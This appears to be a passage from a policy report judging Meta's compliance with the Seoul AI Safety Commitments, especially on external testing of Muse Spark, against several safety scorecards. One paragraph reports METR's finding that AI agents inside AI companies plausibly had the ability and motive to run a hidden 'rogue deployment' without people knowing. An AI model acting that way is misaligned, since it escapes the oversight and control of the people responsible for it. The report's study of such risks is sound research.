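The case against Meta is strongest under Commitment I, in which it promised to consider home governments' evaluations "as appropriate". That wording leaves the judgement to Meta, but a government test of Muse Spark would have been appropriate, given Meta's own high-risk rating for chemical and biological weapons and CAISI's access to expertise on those threats. Five American competitors had found a way to work with CAISI. Meta might reply that Muse Spark was a less urgent case because it trailed its rivals at hacking. It solved 65.4 per cent of the challenges in Cybench, a set of security exercises, while Anthropic reported 93.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. However, those results don't bear on the chemical and biological risks.

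Commitment VIII asks only for an explanation, so Meta did not break it by declining to sign in May or by negotiating through June.

Brennan's statement is the best candidate for an explanation from Meta, but it seems to give too little detail about how governments take part. A press comment could count, and readers could infer from this one that no agreement was yet in force. However, Brennan was answering a newspaper that had already found out about the talks, and spoke about what Meta hoped to do next. Brennan did not say whether officials had seen Muse Spark informally, or whether they would have any part in judging Meta's framework or its adherence to it.

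Secrecy did not keep Google from telling the public in July that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. If no government tested Muse Spark, Meta could have written in its report: "No government body tested this model before release, and we are discussing an agreement with CAISI." If one did, Meta could have said so. Such a statement has become more necessary since August, because the public knows from journalists that Meta consented to the White House system.

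Even less is known about the other two tasks. Meta has promised to send risk summaries to authorities, but these do not amount to an assessment of the framework. California's Senate Bill 53, as enacted, lets the state's attorney general seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own framework. If the law covers Muse Spark, a government could therefore examine Meta's adherence after a suspected breach, even without Meta's invitation. The row for governments can now be added to the other three.

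| | Risks of the models | Adequacy of the safety framework | Adherence to the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Governments** | No pre-deployment testing on public record; institutes tested Llama 3.1 after release; Meta reportedly agreed to voluntary US reviews in August 2026 | Officials could be among the external experts; no names | Internal checks only; no statement on governments |

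## How the Seoul Tracker and other scorecards judged Meta

In February 2025 the Midas Project found that Meta had not publicly met every part of the Seoul commitments. The group's announcement contains no separate verdict on Commitment VIII. Other organisations have since graded Meta on its testing, its safety framework and its general openness, often giving credit for things the pledge doesn't require.

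### How the Tracker works

The Midas Project is an American non-profit founded in early 2024. It is funded by donations and relies mostly on volunteers for its campaigns. When it finds that a company has broken a commitment, it publishes the evidence and presses for change. More than 10,000 people signed its joint open letter about OpenAI's restructuring. Because the group does advocacy as well as research, readers have reason to check its grades against the companies' frameworks, which are public.

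The Tracker covers the sixteen original signatories, which had until 10 February 2025 to publish their frameworks. According to the group's homepage, the Tracker assesses progress on "five key components" of a promise to adopt "red line" policies for evaluating risk. Tyler Johnston, the group's executive director, advised readers not to take the grades too seriously. He called them one opinionated take on the quality of the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented.

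The homepage does not list the five components, and the announcement includes no formula for turning verdicts on them into a letter grade. The Midas Project must have merged or left out some of the eight commitments to arrive at five components. It could have scored Commitment VIII separately. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, set aside Commitments V and VI as too general to evaluate but kept VIII as its own item. The Midas Project may have used Commitments I to IV, which deal with risk assessment, thresholds and the response to crossing them, and added one component for transparency. That is only a guess, but if it is right, Commitment VIII either shared a mark with Commitment VII or had none.

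### The results of February 2025

The Midas Project (2025) announced its results on 19 February. Anthropic had the highest grade, a B-, and six companies had an F. Ten of the sixteen companies had failed to fulfil every component in public, and the Midas Project named three of them: Meta, xAI and Mistral AI.

A summary in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, lists four of the same ten companies as partly complying and six as falling short. The six are presumably those that received an F. Meta is more likely one of the four, because it had published a framework just before the deadline. Neither the announcement nor the summary gives Meta's letter grade, its result on any single component or the reasons for either.

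The letter grades seem to measure more than compliance, since six companies fulfilled every component but none scored above a B-. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, and Johnston complained that the policies differed mostly in how vague they were. Meta's framework was easy to criticize because it promised protection against hacking and theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which leaves Meta to decide how much security to provide.

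A grader could fault Meta for vague thresholds or for that qualification, neither of which concerns the role of outsiders. The Midas Project could therefore have reached the same verdict on Meta even if it had been fully satisfied with what Meta wrote about external experts.

### A strict and a lenient reader

Whether Meta deserved to fail on Commitment VIII in particular depends on what it had published by then, mainly the Frontier AI Framework and the technical paper on Llama 3. A strict reader might require Meta to name the outsiders and address all three tasks, while a lenient reader might accept any explanation.

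| | What Meta had published by February 2025 | Strict reader | Lenient reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risks of the models** | Unnamed external experts might help design tests and assess a model; unnamed specialists helped design a weapons study for Llama 3.1 | Fail: no names | Pass |
| **Adequacy of the safety framework** | Unnamed external experts might attend workshops on new threats | Fail: no names, and a workshop on threats is not a review of the framework | Pass, narrowly |
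| **Adherence to the framework** | No commitment to an outside check | Fail | Nothing to accept |

The strict reader gives Meta nothing. The lenient reader lets it pass overall, because the first row alone is an explanation of some kind.

Neither reading fits the text well. The strict reading requires names, which Commitment VIII does not ask for. But the commitment joins the three tasks with "and", so explaining only one of them is not enough. The best reading seems to be one that requires an explanation of all three tasks but no names. On that reading, Meta passes on the first task, is doubtful on the second and fails on the third, so it had partly kept Commitment VIII by February 2025. If so, the Midas Project was right that Meta had fallen short of the commitments as a whole, whether or not it looked at this one.

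### An ageing verdict

Johnston planned to keep the Tracker up to date for the foreseeable future. But in a March 2026 copy of the homepage, the group still wrote of sixteen companies and a deadline that "has now arrived", although four more companies had signed and the deadline had passed a year earlier. The Midas Project does not appear to have announced a new grade for Meta since April 2026, when Meta published the Advanced AI Scaling Framework and the first Muse Spark report, so the February 2025 grade is best read as a judgment of the Llama period.

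A grader starting again today would have more evidence on the first task. Meta named testers in its Muse Spark reports, and METR studied the most capable internal models at Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, says the companies also shared non-public information, such as how they used the models internally.

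METR concluded that AI agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing. This conclusion covers the companies together, so it doesn't count for or against Meta. METR's access is more relevant here, because it could study how the companies monitored their models as well as what the models could do, and nobody can learn about that monitoring by downloading weights.

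The strict reader would count METR as a named outsider for the first task, provided that Meta itself explained the arrangement.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned to pause development of the most powerful AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven reviewers judged nine companies on 37 indicators for the July 2026 edition, using public evidence and a survey of the companies. Scores follow the American grade-point scale, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

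Meta has stayed near the bottom of that scale. It received a D in July 2025, with a score of 1.06, and another D in December, when *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) counted its marks among the worst possible. In July 2026 it rose to a D+, with a score of 1.32. The grades by domain come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), with those of Anthropic, the top company, for comparison.

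| Domain | Indicators | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | D+ | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | C- | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | D+ | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | D+ | B+ |

Risk assessment is the domain closest to the pledge's first task. It covers both external testing and the tests a company runs itself, so Meta's D+ does not show how well it uses outsiders in particular.

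The reasons behind the earlier grades show how much in-house work counts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Meta a D for risk assessment. Of the seven companies it covered, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for capabilities that could assist biological or cyber terrorism. One reviewer objected that even these three usually failed to explain how a test related to the risk, and also criticised how little third-party evaluation there was. Only the second criticism concerns outside evaluators' involvement, since the first applies to a test whoever runs it.

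Meta's grade for risk assessment then rose from D to D+ over a year in which it published the Muse Spark report, which named outside testers and gave their results. The report may well have helped, although the table of grades does not show which indicators changed. Meta's rise from sixth to fourth in the ranking is weaker evidence of improvement, because two companies that had been ahead of it got worse. xAI fell from a D to an F, and the Chinese developer Z.ai fell from a D to a D-. Although Meta's overall grade rose, the reviewers also found, as Axios reported, that it was one of four leading companies that had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

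The index rewards disclosure as well as practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (December 2025) attributes Anthropic's lead partly to its consistently high transparency in risk assessment. But a company that truthfully said it used no outside testers would keep Commitment VIII on the first task and presumably score badly on external testing in the index.

The institute also keeps an indicator on the Seoul commitments, dated November 2025. Its entry for Meta says that the company signed the commitments and published a framework, but that the extent of implementation "is not clear". Google DeepMind has the same entry. Anthropic and xAI are credited with substantially implementing their frameworks, based on their own survey answers. That is weak evidence, and eight months later xAI had an F overall. The entry for Meta is fair, since Meta has no outside check that could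 show how far it has implemented its framework. However, the entry covers the framework as a whole and does not address whether Meta explained the role of outsiders.

### Scores for frameworks, promises and openness

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, looked only at the frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers scored twelve of them, including Meta's, against 65 criteria. They calculated that a company that matched its best peer on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the current median of about 18 per cent. They also complained that the commitments were so vague that outsiders could hardly tell whether companies had kept them.

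One of SaferAI's criteria, third-party vetting of test methods, comes close to the subject of Commitment VIII. But SaferAI gives credit for having the vetting, not for clearly explaining that there is none. METR's comparison of frameworks is more neutral. It lists Meta's framework among those with accountability provisions. The listing records that Meta wrote about accountability, but doesn't rate how well Meta did so or show whether any outsider takes part.

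Unlike the Seoul pledge, the White House commitments began with a promise to test systems internally and externally before release. Meta was one of seven companies that made them in July 2023, ten months before Seoul, and nine others followed by July 2024. The 2025 study of how well companies kept these commitments scored them on what they had publicly disclosed, so a company that used outside testers in secret could earn no credit for it. A test of Commitment VIII would also depend on disclosure. But a score on one can't be used as a score on the other, because a company that disclosed it had no outside testers would be admitting that it broke the White House promise, while the same admission would help it keep the Seoul pledge.

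The scorecard most similar to Commitment VIII comes from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which scores companies on openness itself. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which draws on the model card for Llama 4, Meta earned the point for explaining how it acquires training data. It had said that it uses public and licensed data as well as information from its own products, including public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's conversations with its chatbot. The point was for disclosing this practice, whether or not readers approve of it. Under a similar rule for outside involvement, Meta would earn a point for each of the three tasks it explained.

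Meta also did poorly in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), finishing in the bottom half of thirteen companies, along with Alibaba and DeepSeek. All three publish model weights, and the index's five open-weight developers as a group outscored the eight closed ones in every domain, so Meta was less forthcoming than its open releases would suggest. The index covers many subjects besides outside involvement, such as training data and model size, and Meta's low position could come mostly from those. Still, the result weakens the argument that open weights are an explanation in themselves, because Meta had released Llama 4's weights and still left much about the model unexplained.
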